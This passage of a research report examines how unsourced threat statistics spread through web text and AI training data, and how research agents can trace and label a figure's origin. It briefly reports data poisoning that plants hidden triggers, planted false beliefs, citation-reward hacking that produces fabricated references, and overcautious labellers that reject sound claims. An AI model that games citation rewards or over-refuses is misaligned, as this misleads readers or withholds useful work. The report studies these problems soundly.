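A large share of new web text now comes from AI. In October 2025 the marketing company Graphite published an analysis of 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. An AI detector classed about half of the new articles as AI-written by late 2024, and the share stayed roughly level until the sample ended in May 2025. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, checked 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. It detected some AI text on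 74 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent seemed to be entirely AI-written. The two estimates count different things and rely on detectors that make mistakes. Neither measures how many of the pages contain statistics.

Many reports compiled by agents never leave the organisation that ordered them. The hospital group would probably keep its phishing report on an internal network, where no crawler could reach it. But vendors and industry bodies publish theirs, as the Cloud Security Alliance did with its AI-assisted research notes.

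Academic publishing provides good evidence that models' mistakes get past human checks. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled the title of one of his preprints, but the reference named the wrong journal and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper acknowledged that a language model had suggested the reference, and the journal corrected it in March 2026.

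To estimate how common this is, *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025. The reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. If the same rate applied to all 7 million or so publications of that year, there would be about

7,000,000 × 65 / 4,000 ≈ 114,000

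with an invalid reference. The true number could well be higher, because nobody checked the other 3,900 by hand, though people also make some of these errors without any help from AI.

A later model can learn a figure from a published page only if that page is included in its training set. Anyone can check whether Common Crawl has a copy of the page, but most developers don't disclose which pages they kept for training.

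### Why repetition matters in training

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Each time "close within six months of a cyberattack" follows "60 per cent of small businesses" in a training document, training makes the model slightly more likely to produce that continuation. Models therefore tend to recall a fact better the more often it appears in their training data.

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent of those with about 10,000. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, it did worse on the related questions, which suggests the documents caused the difference.

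The familiarity of the names in a fact also matters. According to *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), models may recognise that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but struggle with the same fact when it starts from the lesser-known Raul. Similarly, a model could recall the 60 per cent figure when asked about small businesses without connecting it to the little-known statement in which the National Cyber Security Alliance disowned it.

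Truth usually has an advantage because errors differ from one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If half the documents give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over *N* wrong ones, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and 0.5/*N* to each wrong one. More generally, if a share *w* of the documents is wrong, a wrong answer overtakes the right one only when

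*w*/*N* > 1 − *w*, or *w* > *N*/(*N* + 1).

Documents that repeat a laundered figure all give the same wrong number, so that number becomes more common than the correct one once over half of the documents are wrong. If there were ten different wrong numbers, more than 91 per cent of the documents would have to be wrong before any of them became more common than the correct one. If 900 pages repeat the 60 per cent figure and 100 report that nobody can support it, a model that follows frequencies will favour the figure nine to one. The debunking pages also rarely offer a better number, and most of them repeat the false one to reject it.

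Real models can do better than this. The same paper reports that they tend to prefer correct answers even when each problem appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. As the title suggests, this may be because right answers often follow common rules, which makes them easier to learn than arbitrary mistakes. That would help with arithmetic, but not with the number of small businesses that close after a cyberattack, because no rule predicts it.

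### A false count of arsonists

The closest experiment to training a model on a false threat statistic used a false claim about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales announced that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of whom had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, and then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

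They also asked how many people faced charges over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and 100. The true number is below 50, so an answer above either threshold would lead to a wrong decision.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

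The models trained on the misleading posts had clearly learned the story, since ten of the 12 prompts never mentioned arson. But only seven of their 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so anyone who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones. As training continued, the number almost disappeared from the replies about charges, from 22 of 48 to three of 48, while wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. (The posts can't explain all of these, because models trained on neutral text often guessed 133.)

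In a further test, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" and gave the correct number, 24, led to false claims of arrests in seven of 12 answers. The same wording with the number 183 led to false claims of arrests in eight of 12. Passages that gave 183 but described charges led to no false claims of arrests.

A model trained on articles about the 80 per cent ransomware figure might therefore fail to reproduce the number but still write that AI drives most ransomware attacks. Similarly, the sponsor of the small-business bill in Congress still referred to "a majority of small businesses" after the 60 per cent figure was dropped.

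False text was far more concentrated in the experiment than it would be in training data from the web. The posts made up 1.76 per cent of the training text, or about one token (a word or part of a word) in 57. If 5,000 web pages each devoted 100 tokens to a threat figure, those tokens would make up one in 30 million of a 15-trillion-token training set.

Smaller doses can still have an effect. Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased a model's harmful output by about 5 per cent. That misinformation was still 300 times as concentrated as the threat figure. But the number of documents may matter more than their share. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and others found in 2025 that 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of every size tested. The trigger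 was a made-up phrase, though, so nothing else in the training text competed with it.

### Text that is marked as false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models absorb false claims, for example that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, an AI wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including invented news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

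The model usually learned the claim unless it was plainly absurd. It used the false oven temperature when writing software for a smart oven, and mostly kept to such claims when told that it had recently been trained on false information. Disclaimers that the documents were false barely reduced its belief in plausible claims, and most bad threat statistics are plausible enough that people repeat them.

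The credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues replaced well-known institutions with invented ones, or removed them, without much effect on what the model learned. By contrast, *Whose Facts Win?* found that models generally prefer credible sources when they compare pages in a prompt. The variety of the documents mattered more than credibility. Training on many kinds of documents did not make the model more likely to state the claim when asked directly, but it did make the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks. A laundered figure also appears in many kinds of documents, such as blogs, brochures, news articles and testimony.

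In the bushfire experiment, corrected text worked better than a disclaimer. Models trained on posts rewritten with the right facts made only three false claims of arrests in 36 answers, though no model in any group learned to report the correct number, 24. This suggests that MIT Sloan's rewrite of its ransomware article, which removed the number, may have been better for future models than keeping the old text under a warning. But it was worse for human readers, who can no longer see what the university had claimed.

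Correcting a model after it has learned something false is less reliable. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then trained them on the true ones. Afterwards the models preferred the true capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons. The models also answered yes-or-no questions, and a fixed program used the answers to pick the capital from eight cities. The program picked correctly 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4 per cent when the models had received the same correction without first learning false capitals.

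In that test, the false statements had replaced the true ones. When the training data included both, as web data would, accuracy after correction was 82.7 per cent, so most of the damage may occur only when the true statements are missing.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented error to pass from old text into language models is a meaningless phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", rather than a number. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced it to papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software used to digitise the papers read straight across two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other.

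Snoswell and his colleagues gave several models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded that the models had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. By then it had appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. One of these was the subject of a contested retraction, and another was corrected.

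It is less certain that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" passed from models back into print. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Some later authors may have got it from a chatbot, and others from a mistranslation or from one another. The phrase was easy to trace because nobody would write it on purpose, whereas a figure such as "80 per cent" appears on millions of pages for unrelated reasons and is harder to trace.

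### How AI tools treat retracted papers

Nobody has measured how models treat withdrawn threat figures, but *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, May 2026) tested how AI tools handle retracted scientific papers. The researchers chose the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted. They asked nine free AI tools for an overview of each paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

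| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three tools at the bottom are products for researchers, and none handled any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on databases that update too rarely. The abstract overstates the error rates for the overviews. It gives them as "exceeding 40%" in several tools, but in the paper's table only SciSpace exceeded 40 per cent, and four others were at exactly 40.

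The overview scores may overstate how well the tools did, because a tool that never found the retracted paper got credit for leaving it out. But repeating a retracted paper's conclusion isn't always a mistake. One of the 15 was a trial of the Mediterranean diet that was republished after a new analysis with broadly the same result.

The study also can't separate what the models had learned in training from what their searches found. It covers free versions from the summer of 2025, and companies have since replaced most of those models. Even so, a withdrawn threat figure should be harder to catch than a retracted paper. Journals mark retractions, and the Retraction Watch database lists them in a form software can check, but threat statistics have no such register.

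### Why this is not model collapse

A laundered figure can persist in later models without model collapse, the loss of variety that people often discuss in connection with AI-written training text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described collapse in *Nature* in 2024. If each new model trains on the output of the last, rare words and unusual facts disappear first, because a sample of the output tends to miss them. After several generations the text becomes repetitive and finally meaningless. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found in experiments that keeping the original human text and adding model output to it largely prevents this. More human text would not, however, remove a false figure that humans also repeat. The 60 per cent figure spread through text written by people, and a model could still repeat it while being fluent and right about almost everything else.

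### Reasons the loop may break

Developers usually remove duplicate pages from crawled text before training on it, partly because models memorise text that they see many times. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. Deduplication could remove a near-verbatim copy such as Red Sky Alliance's version of the SecureWorld article on AI ransomware. It would probably keep most paraphrases, since software that looks for similar text also missed every AI rewrite in Metales and colleagues' test.

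Developers also filter pages for quality, often with a program that gives higher scores to text resembling textbooks or encyclopedias. This might exclude a thin statistics round-up full of advertising. But the score depends on how a page is written, so a false figure in a well-written government report would pass easily.

A model may also learn to distinguish reliable pages from unreliable ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues that false statements tend to occur together, so a model predicts text better by tracking whether a page is reliable. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. However, such labels mark events that the article presents as not having happened, rather than journalists' mistakes. A laundered figure also tends to appear on pages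 that are otherwise accurate, so the model would have little basis for treating it as unreliable.

The strongest argument against the loop is that models also learn debunkings. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested myths such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. The web contains plenty of text for and against these myths, yet models endorsed them less than people did. Claude Opus likewise recalled some debunkings in Jiao and colleagues' real cases of circular reporting. Psychologists have written a whole book about the myths, and journalists investigated the 60 per cent figure, so a current model may well identify that figure as unfounded. But most vendor statistics never attract that much attention.

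### Why nobody has followed a figure all the way round

To show that a later model learned a laundered figure in training, a researcher would have to show that the model repeats the figure because of particular pages in its training data. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) describes this kind of tracing as an open problem. Existing methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but the estimates are rough and take a lot of computation. Silvello considers the task realistic only for open models with documented training data, and the most widely used models are not open.

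The 80 per cent ransomware figure would suit such a study because its origin can be dated to April 2025. Researchers could take two open models from the same developer, one with training data that ends before that month and one with data that ends a year later, and ask both, without a search tool, how much ransomware uses AI. If only the newer model answered "about 80 per cent", they could search its training data for the working paper and pages that repeat its figure. They could then retrain a small version without those pages to see whether the answer changed. They would also have to ask about the claim in several ways, because the model might have learned that most ransomware uses AI without retaining the exact figure.

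## What should an agent do with a figure whose origin it cannot find?

An agent that can't trace a figure can omit it, attribute it to a page it has read, report it with a stated doubt, or keep searching. The hospital group's agent would face this choice if it had found the news article and the statistics round-up with the 61 per cent figure, but not Harrow Mail's survey.

| Choice | Sentence in the report |
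|---|---|
| Omit | "We found no reliable figure for how many companies receive AI-written phishing emails." |
| Attribute | "A news article from April 2023 reported that 61% of companies suspected they had received an AI-written phishing email in the past year." |
| State the doubt | "A figure of 61% circulates online, but it seems to come from one 2023 survey that we could not find, so we don't know which companies took part." |
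| Keep searching, and find the survey | "In March 2023, Harrow Mail, which sells email filters, surveyed 212 IT managers among its customers, and 61% suspected that their company had received an AI-written phishing email in the past year." |

Leaving the figure out protects later readers best, because nobody can copy it from the report. The report often loses little, as when MIT Sloan dropped its 80 per cent figure and kept its advice. But omission doesn't warn a manager who has already seen the 61 per cent figure elsewhere. The agent should at least mention the gap, as the sentence in the table does, so that readers know the question is still open.

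Attribution is accurate if the agent names only pages it has opened. But the next writer can shorten "a news article reported that 61% of companies" to "61% of companies" and cite the hospital group.

A stated doubt works better if it gives a reason. "Some estimates suggest" is vague and easy to delete, whereas "we could not find the survey" gives the next writer something to check. Jiao and colleagues found that models can act on such warnings, but this depends partly on the instructions. GPT-4o-mini missed an explicit note about the weak origin in four of 100 cases when the prompt asked how well established the answer was, and in 28 when it did not.

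More searching is worthwhile if the answer could change a decision. A rough estimate of its value is

value of searching = *p* × *q* × *V*

where *p* is the chance of finding the origin, *q* is the chance that the origin would change the decision, and *V* is the cost of deciding wrongly. If the hospital group is about to spend $50,000 on filters, with *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.1, the search is worth up to $2,000. If the figure only decorates the introduction, *q* is close to zero and the agent should leave the figure out.

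An agent that cannot find a figure's origin should state its doubt if the decision depends on the figure or if readers have probably seen it already. Attribution alone is not enough in either case.

### What intelligence analysts and fact-checkers do

*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 US Intelligence Community directive known as ICD 206, tells analysts to cite the "most original source" that has the information in a usable form. They should also describe whatever affects the source's quality, such as its access to the facts, motives, possible bias and expertise. If the text names a source, the description should appear there too, not just in an endnote. An agent following this rule for the survey would write "Harrow Mail, which sells email filters".

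Several of the directive's other rules suit threat statistics. Analysts should point out when information is much older than the document that contains it, as with a 2023 survey in a round-up "updated for 2026". They must keep a copy of a source that may change, such as a web page, for at least a year. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which of them are "meaningfully corroborative". Here that could be one sentence saying that both pages seem to rely on the same survey.

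A companion standard, ICS 206-01, covers public and commercial data. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to intelligence practice, when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. A statistics round-up is one such provider. Since an update in December 2024, the standard has also treated AI tools as sources, so an analyst who relies on a research agent's report should cite the agent as well as the pages it found. The standard is unclassified, so companies can use it too, according to Federal News Network.

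Intelligence analysts also grade what they receive. The Admiralty Code, in wide use since the 1940s according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), grades the source and the information separately. *Admiralty Scale*, a machine-readable version, lists the grades as follows.

| Source | Reliability | Information | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
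| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's history and the number reflects the particular report, according to Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*. The 80 per cent ransomware figure shows why the two ratings need to be separate. An analyst could reasonably have given MIT a B, but the claim deserved a 6 because the paper never established which gangs used AI. The untraced 61 per cent would be F6, which is different from E5, an improbable claim from an unreliable source. An agent that confuses F6 with E5 will dismiss figures that are merely unverified.

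Each claim drawn from a vendor's survey needs its own grade. The claim that 61 per cent of Harrow Mail's respondents suspected an email was written by AI is probably true and might earn a 2, but the claim that 61 per cent of all companies received such an email is a 6. An AI agent needs to take particular care with grade 1, because it can mistake five pages that repeat one survey for confirmation by other sources.

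In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network asks organisations to use primary sources where suitable ones exist and to explain any use of a secondary source. They must also disclose any interests of a source that could affect its evidence. Key claims need more than one named source unless only one is relevant. An agent could satisfy that rule by naming the article and the round-up, so for statistics it should require sources whose figures have separate origins.

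Check Please's *SIFT* also teaches tracing claims to their original context, as the last of four steps, after stopping, investigating the source, and finding better coverage. A college guide, FSCJ Library's *SIFT*, adds that stories usually become more distorted as they circulate but sometimes improve. For example, a journalist may have asked Harrow Mail for its sample size or found a mistake in its arithmetic. An agent that reaches the origin should therefore keep any corrections it found along the way.

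### A record that travels with the figure

When an agent writes a summary, it can easily lose the information these practices produce. A provenance record is a short structured note, attached to the figure, that keeps this information. The table shows how the hospital group's agent could fill one in before and after finding the survey.

| Field | Article and round-up only | Survey found |
|---|---|---|
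| Value | 61% | 61% |
| Population | "Companies", sample unknown | 212 IT managers among Harrow Mail's customers |
| Period | Year to March 2023, according to the article | Year to March 2023 |
| Definition | Suspects that it received an AI-written phishing email | The same, for at least one email |
| Origin | Unnamed survey | Harrow Mail's customer survey |
| Who paid | Unknown | Harrow Mail, which sells email filters |
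| Independent origins | Probably one | One |
| Origin opened | No | Yes |

Even the incomplete record is enough to stop a later agent from changing "suspects" to "suffered" or counting the two pages as separate evidence. It should also include the date of the last check, because Harrow Mail might withdraw the survey afterwards.

The agent that reads the pages has to start the record, since it may be the only agent that sees them. In the system that Câmara and colleagues describe, the record would then have to pass from the reader through the mini-report to the writer.

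### LaunderBench's hand-off experiment

Jiao and colleagues tested whether a record like this survives a hand-off better than an ordinary summary does. A model read the five pages of a LaunderBench scenario and wrote a short briefing. In the next step, a model with access to the briefing but not the pages wrote the answer for the user.

The model also filled in a record with the value, the type of source, whether it had verified the value, and the basis for that judgement. The source type could be independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown. In one version of the test, the answering step received only the briefing, and in another it also received the record. In a third version, Claude Opus wrote both the briefing and the record. The table gives results for the 100 weak-origin scenarios.

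| Model | Weak origins it labelled correctly | Laundered, own briefing only | Laundered, own briefing and record | Laundered, Opus's briefing and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o labelled the origin as weak in 97 scenarios when the form required a label, yet 76 answers written from its own briefing presented the claim as established because the briefing had left that judgement out. When the record was included with the briefing, only three answers presented the claim as established, all in the three scenarios that GPT-4o had mislabelled. Including the record helped GPT-4o-mini much less because most of its labels were wrong.

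With Opus's records, the four cheaper models laundered none of the 400 weak claims and accepted all 384 sound ones from the matched controls. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the models following instructions, not to any improvement in judging evidence. The models' responses to wrong labels support this explanation. When GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling, it classed 41 weak-origin scenarios as having independent sources. The four models then presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers based on those labels, and in none of the 236 answers where the label was right.

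The record can be written in English instead of computer code. Jiao and colleagues had a program convert the same fields into a fixed English sentence, and the results were identical. But when Opus was told to write a prose briefing explaining how well grounded the value was, it added qualifications of its own, and the four models accepted only 344 of the 384 sound claims. A system should therefore copy the record from one agent to the next and not let a model rewrite it. A copied record can also override a misleading summary. When the models received their own, typically confident briefing beside Opus's record, they still laundered none of the 400 weak claims.

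The choice of model to fill in the record therefore matters a great deal. Nine of the 20 models tested as labellers got every weak-origin scenario and every control right, including the cheap gpt-5-mini and Claude Haiku. That result may overstate some models' ability. In the rewiring probe, whose neutral pages are more like a vendor's survey, Haiku correctly named and counted the shared origin in only 17 of 100 cases. A labeller for threat reports should therefore pass both tests.

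The experiment also passed on only one claim at a time. A threat report may have dozens of figures, and nobody has yet shown that agents keep each record attached to the right figure.

### Auditing every claim

Rasheed and colleagues propose something more ambitious than a note for each statistic. They want every claim in a research report to be easy to audit, and in February 2026 they suggested four measures, which they call the Auditable Autonomous Research standard:

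- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can follow through the agent's reasoning to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the average time, in minutes, that an expert needs to verify a claim.

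To make these measurable, the agent would build a graph as it works. The graph links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims, and each link shows whether one item supports, contradicts or refines another. Checks run while the agent writes, and claims that fail stay out of the report. Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking afterwards is too late, because errors have already built on one another and nobody can recover the reasoning.

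The third measure would help with threat statistics. If one vendor reports 61 per cent and another 12, an agent should disclose both instead of choosing one or writing "up to 61 per cent". The first two measures, coverage and soundness, would miss the Harrow Mail problem. An agent that copied the sentence from two round-ups would score 1.0 on both. The graph cannot show that one page copied another, because its definition allows no links into a source. Adding a "copied from" link would fix this, and the agent could then count origins instead of pages.

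Rasheed and colleagues also define a report as auditable only if verifying it takes far less effort than producing it. This makes sense if producing it means the days a person would have spent on the research. But if an agent writes the report in ten minutes, no expert could check 20 figures in much less time. Rasheed and colleagues give a worked example but no experiment, so it is unclear how well an agent could build such a graph from real web pages.

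### Why a second model is not a second source

A system could also ask another model to approve a doubtful figure. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that such approval adds nothing to the evidence.

They define a claim's warrant as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from those observations to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule that somebody has validated, such as a mathematical derivation. They divide an agent's tools into three classes. An *observer*, such as a database query, reports on the outside world. A *computation*, such as sorting, transforms existing observations. A *generator*, such as a language model, produces new statements, which should never count as observations.

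Common agent software doesn't make this distinction. For example, an agent might call a tool named "risk expert" that is really another language model. If the tool returns "high risk", the software stores that answer as it would a database result, and the agent then treats a guess as a fact. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. It can overlap with statistic laundering, but in semantic laundering the claim gains standing by passing through software rather than by being repeated.

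Romanchuk and Bondar's central result, the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", assumes that a system treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements from language models influence whether a claim counts as established. Under these conditions, one model's statement can help justify another's without new outside evidence, and the system cannot rule out this circular justification. A stronger model or an AI judge doesn't help, because it also only generates statements. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the result as architectural rather than empirical. It follows directly from the assumptions, so its value depends on whether a given system meets them.

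The three classes leave a gap for threat statistics. A tool that fetches a web page is an observer, but it has observed only that the page contains "61%", not what happened to any company. If the software marks the figure as an observation, it treats the vendor's claim as a measurement. The record therefore has to distinguish between the agent reading a figure and somebody measuring it.

The argument also seems to conflict with LaunderBench, where labels from a language model clearly improved the answers. Opus read the citations in the pages correctly, though it made no new observation. The 159 errors that followed from wrong labels are what Romanchuk and Bondar would predict. Their remedy of treating everything from a generator as weak evidence would be too strict for a research agent, because it would also mark down an accurate summary of two laboratory records. A workable compromise would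 be to let a model lower a figure's standing freely, but raise it only by citing an origin it has opened and a passage that software can find on the page.

### Length, cost and excess caution

Describing a figure's source takes more words. The laundered version, "61% of companies have suffered AI-driven phishing attacks", has eight words, and the full version in the first table has 32. Twenty such figures would add 480 words, or about a page. Intelligence analysts face the same problem, and the Intelligence Community directive tells them to avoid exhaustive source lists. The agent can keep the full record in a file or an appendix and print only the details that would change how a reader uses the number, usually who was in the sample, when the data was collected, and who paid for it. It can also save space by omitting figures that don't support any point in the report.

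Labelling costs little. At July 2026 prices, Jiao and colleagues paid $11.30 per 1,000 scenarios, or about a cent each, for Opus to read the pages and write the briefing and record. With gpt-5-mini, they paid $1.40 per 1,000. Writing an answer from the record cost less than a hundredth of a cent. These prices don't include finding the origin on the open web, which may take many searches, so an agent should reserve that effort for figures that could affect a decision. Rasheed and colleagues answer a similar objection about delay by pointing out that a short check takes less time than experts spend reconstructing what an agent did.

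Excess caution is a more serious problem. A labeller that calls everything weak will stop all laundering but make the report useless. Mistral-7B, a small open model, flagged all 100 weak origins in LaunderBench but recognised only one of the 96 sound controls. Security teams can't rely on such a labeller, because the first report of a new attack normally has a single source. An agent that rejected every single-source claim in December 2020 would have ignored FireEye's first account of the SolarWinds campaign.

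Jiao and colleagues added a count of independent sources to the record they released because their original labels had no option for one genuine source that other pages repeat. For a threat report, the record should show whether the agent opened a figure's single origin and found its method explained there, or never found the origin. The agent can report the first kind of figure with a description of the source, but it should state its doubt about the second kind or leave it out.

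### When nobody outside can open the data

Some figures come from sources an agent can't access, however long it searches. A security company can't publish its customers' attack logs, and an AI developer can't publish its users' conversations. ICD 206 requires government agencies to remove the sourcing from analytic products before public release, so an official figure may be well founded even though an outside reader can't trace it.

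An agent should treat a figure based on closed data as traceable if it has found the document in which the data's owner first reported the figure. That document is the origin, and the agent can open it even though the data are closed. The "origin opened" field therefore needs a third value besides yes and no, for a report that is open while its data are not. The sentence that gives the figure should also state this limit, for example "according to the company's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect". Pangea Research similarly recommends that citations of paid databases make it clear that readers may have to buy access to check a claim.

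Vendors could make their figures easier to check without naming customers. A company can publish its definition of an AI-enabled attack, the period covered, the number of customers it monitored, and the counts behind a percentage. It can also let an outside auditor see the records under a confidentiality agreement. If it publishes none of these details, an agent can reasonably give its figure less weight than a competitor's figure that comes with them, even though the agent can't inspect either company's logs.

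## How can this behaviour be trained and tested?

Developers can change how an agent treats sources by training its model or by rewriting its instructions. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A poorly chosen score for citations can therefore train the agent to launder statistics.

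### What a citation reward measures

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses the citation reward

reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × format.

A language model judges support by comparing each statement with the passage cited for it, and gives the top rating to a statement almost identical to the passage. *DR Tulu* (2025) combines similar measures. Its format score is the share of citations that lead to a passage in the agent's store, and each cited claim scores 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. Neither reward depends on where the cited page got its information.

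Suppose two agents report on the Harrow Mail survey. The first copies a sentence from a statistics round-up and cites five pages that repeat the survey's findings. The second opens the survey, describes its 212 respondents and cites it once.

| Scoring rule | Five echoes | One opened origin |
|---|---|---|
| One point per working citation | 5 | 1 |
| Share of citations that support the claim | 100% | 100% |
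| 0.6 × support + 0.4 × format | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One point per independent origin opened | 0 | 1 |

The first rule favours the echoes by five to one. The next two produce a tie, so an agent has no reason to do the extra searching. It can even be risky, because some training methods give no reward to an attempt that exceeds a limit on length or searches. Only the last rule favours the second agent, and it should be scored as a share of the report's figures, not as a count. Otherwise an agent could earn points by adding easily traced figures that nobody needs.

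Some evidence suggests that scoring citations by appearance favours quantity. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models 900 questions before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. This model scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

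Those answers also contained more invented references. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not, in the main analysis, in the base models. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi concludes that rewards "possibly, but not proven" caused this, because the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. An experiment would have to change the reward during training to settle the question. The study tested invented references, but an agent with a search engine can more easily collect real sources that repeat a statistic than invent convincing papers.

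### Rewards that go further

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on difficult questions with known answers. A language model first split each question into about ten statements. The agent earned credit for a statement only if its response named the people or things involved, its cited pages supported the statement, and other supported statements linked it to the final answer. The total reward was

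reward = *c* × (0.7 + 0.3 × *s*),

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the share of statements credited, relative to the best attempt at the same question.

The new reward raised the average score on four search benchmarks by 5.1 points for a small model and 2.6 for a larger one, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. When the agents could work with twice as much text, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. On a set of questions that all versions of the larger model could answer, rewarding only correct answers had reduced the average number of cited pages from 3.8 to 3.5. The new reward increased it to 4.3 and also increased the number of statements that met all three conditions.

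The precautions in this training also matter. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't raise its score by citing more. When they removed the requirement to link statements to the answer, the agents learned to get credit for irrelevant facts. When they rewarded citations in wrong answers too, the small model's average fell to 27.1, below the 30.3 it had scored before reinforcement learning.

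A developer can't reward only correct answers about a threat statistic when nobody knows the true figure. A training task could instead contain a planted origin for the statistic, and the agent would earn the reward only by finding it.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) comes close to this. It trains a small model to find the paper that a researcher cited in a given passage, and rewards it only for choosing the right paper, not for the steps it took. But the researcher may have cited a paper that only repeats the claim, as many did in Greenberg's study of the muscle disease. Training on such citations would teach a model to reproduce people's citing habits, including the bad ones. For threat reports, the model should be trained to find the original source, as established by a citation-chain audit.

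Another option is to reward credible sources. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026), part of the reward for choosing where to search is a "trust" score from a language model. This could steer an agent away from thin round-ups, but it wouldn't solve the problem of echoed statistics, because MIT and an EU agency that repeats a vendor's number would both receive high trust scores.

### A reward for independent origins

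Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, studied echoes in 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, where several of the researchers work. All the answers had passed the service's own check for correctness, yet 85 (33.2 per cent) cited several pages without independent origins.

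Their scale runs from 1 to 7, and an answer's label is the number of the first test it fails:

1. It cites a relevant page for its main claim.
2. At least two cited pages support the claim.
3. Those pages go back to at least two independent origins.
4. The answer notices any conflict between its sources.
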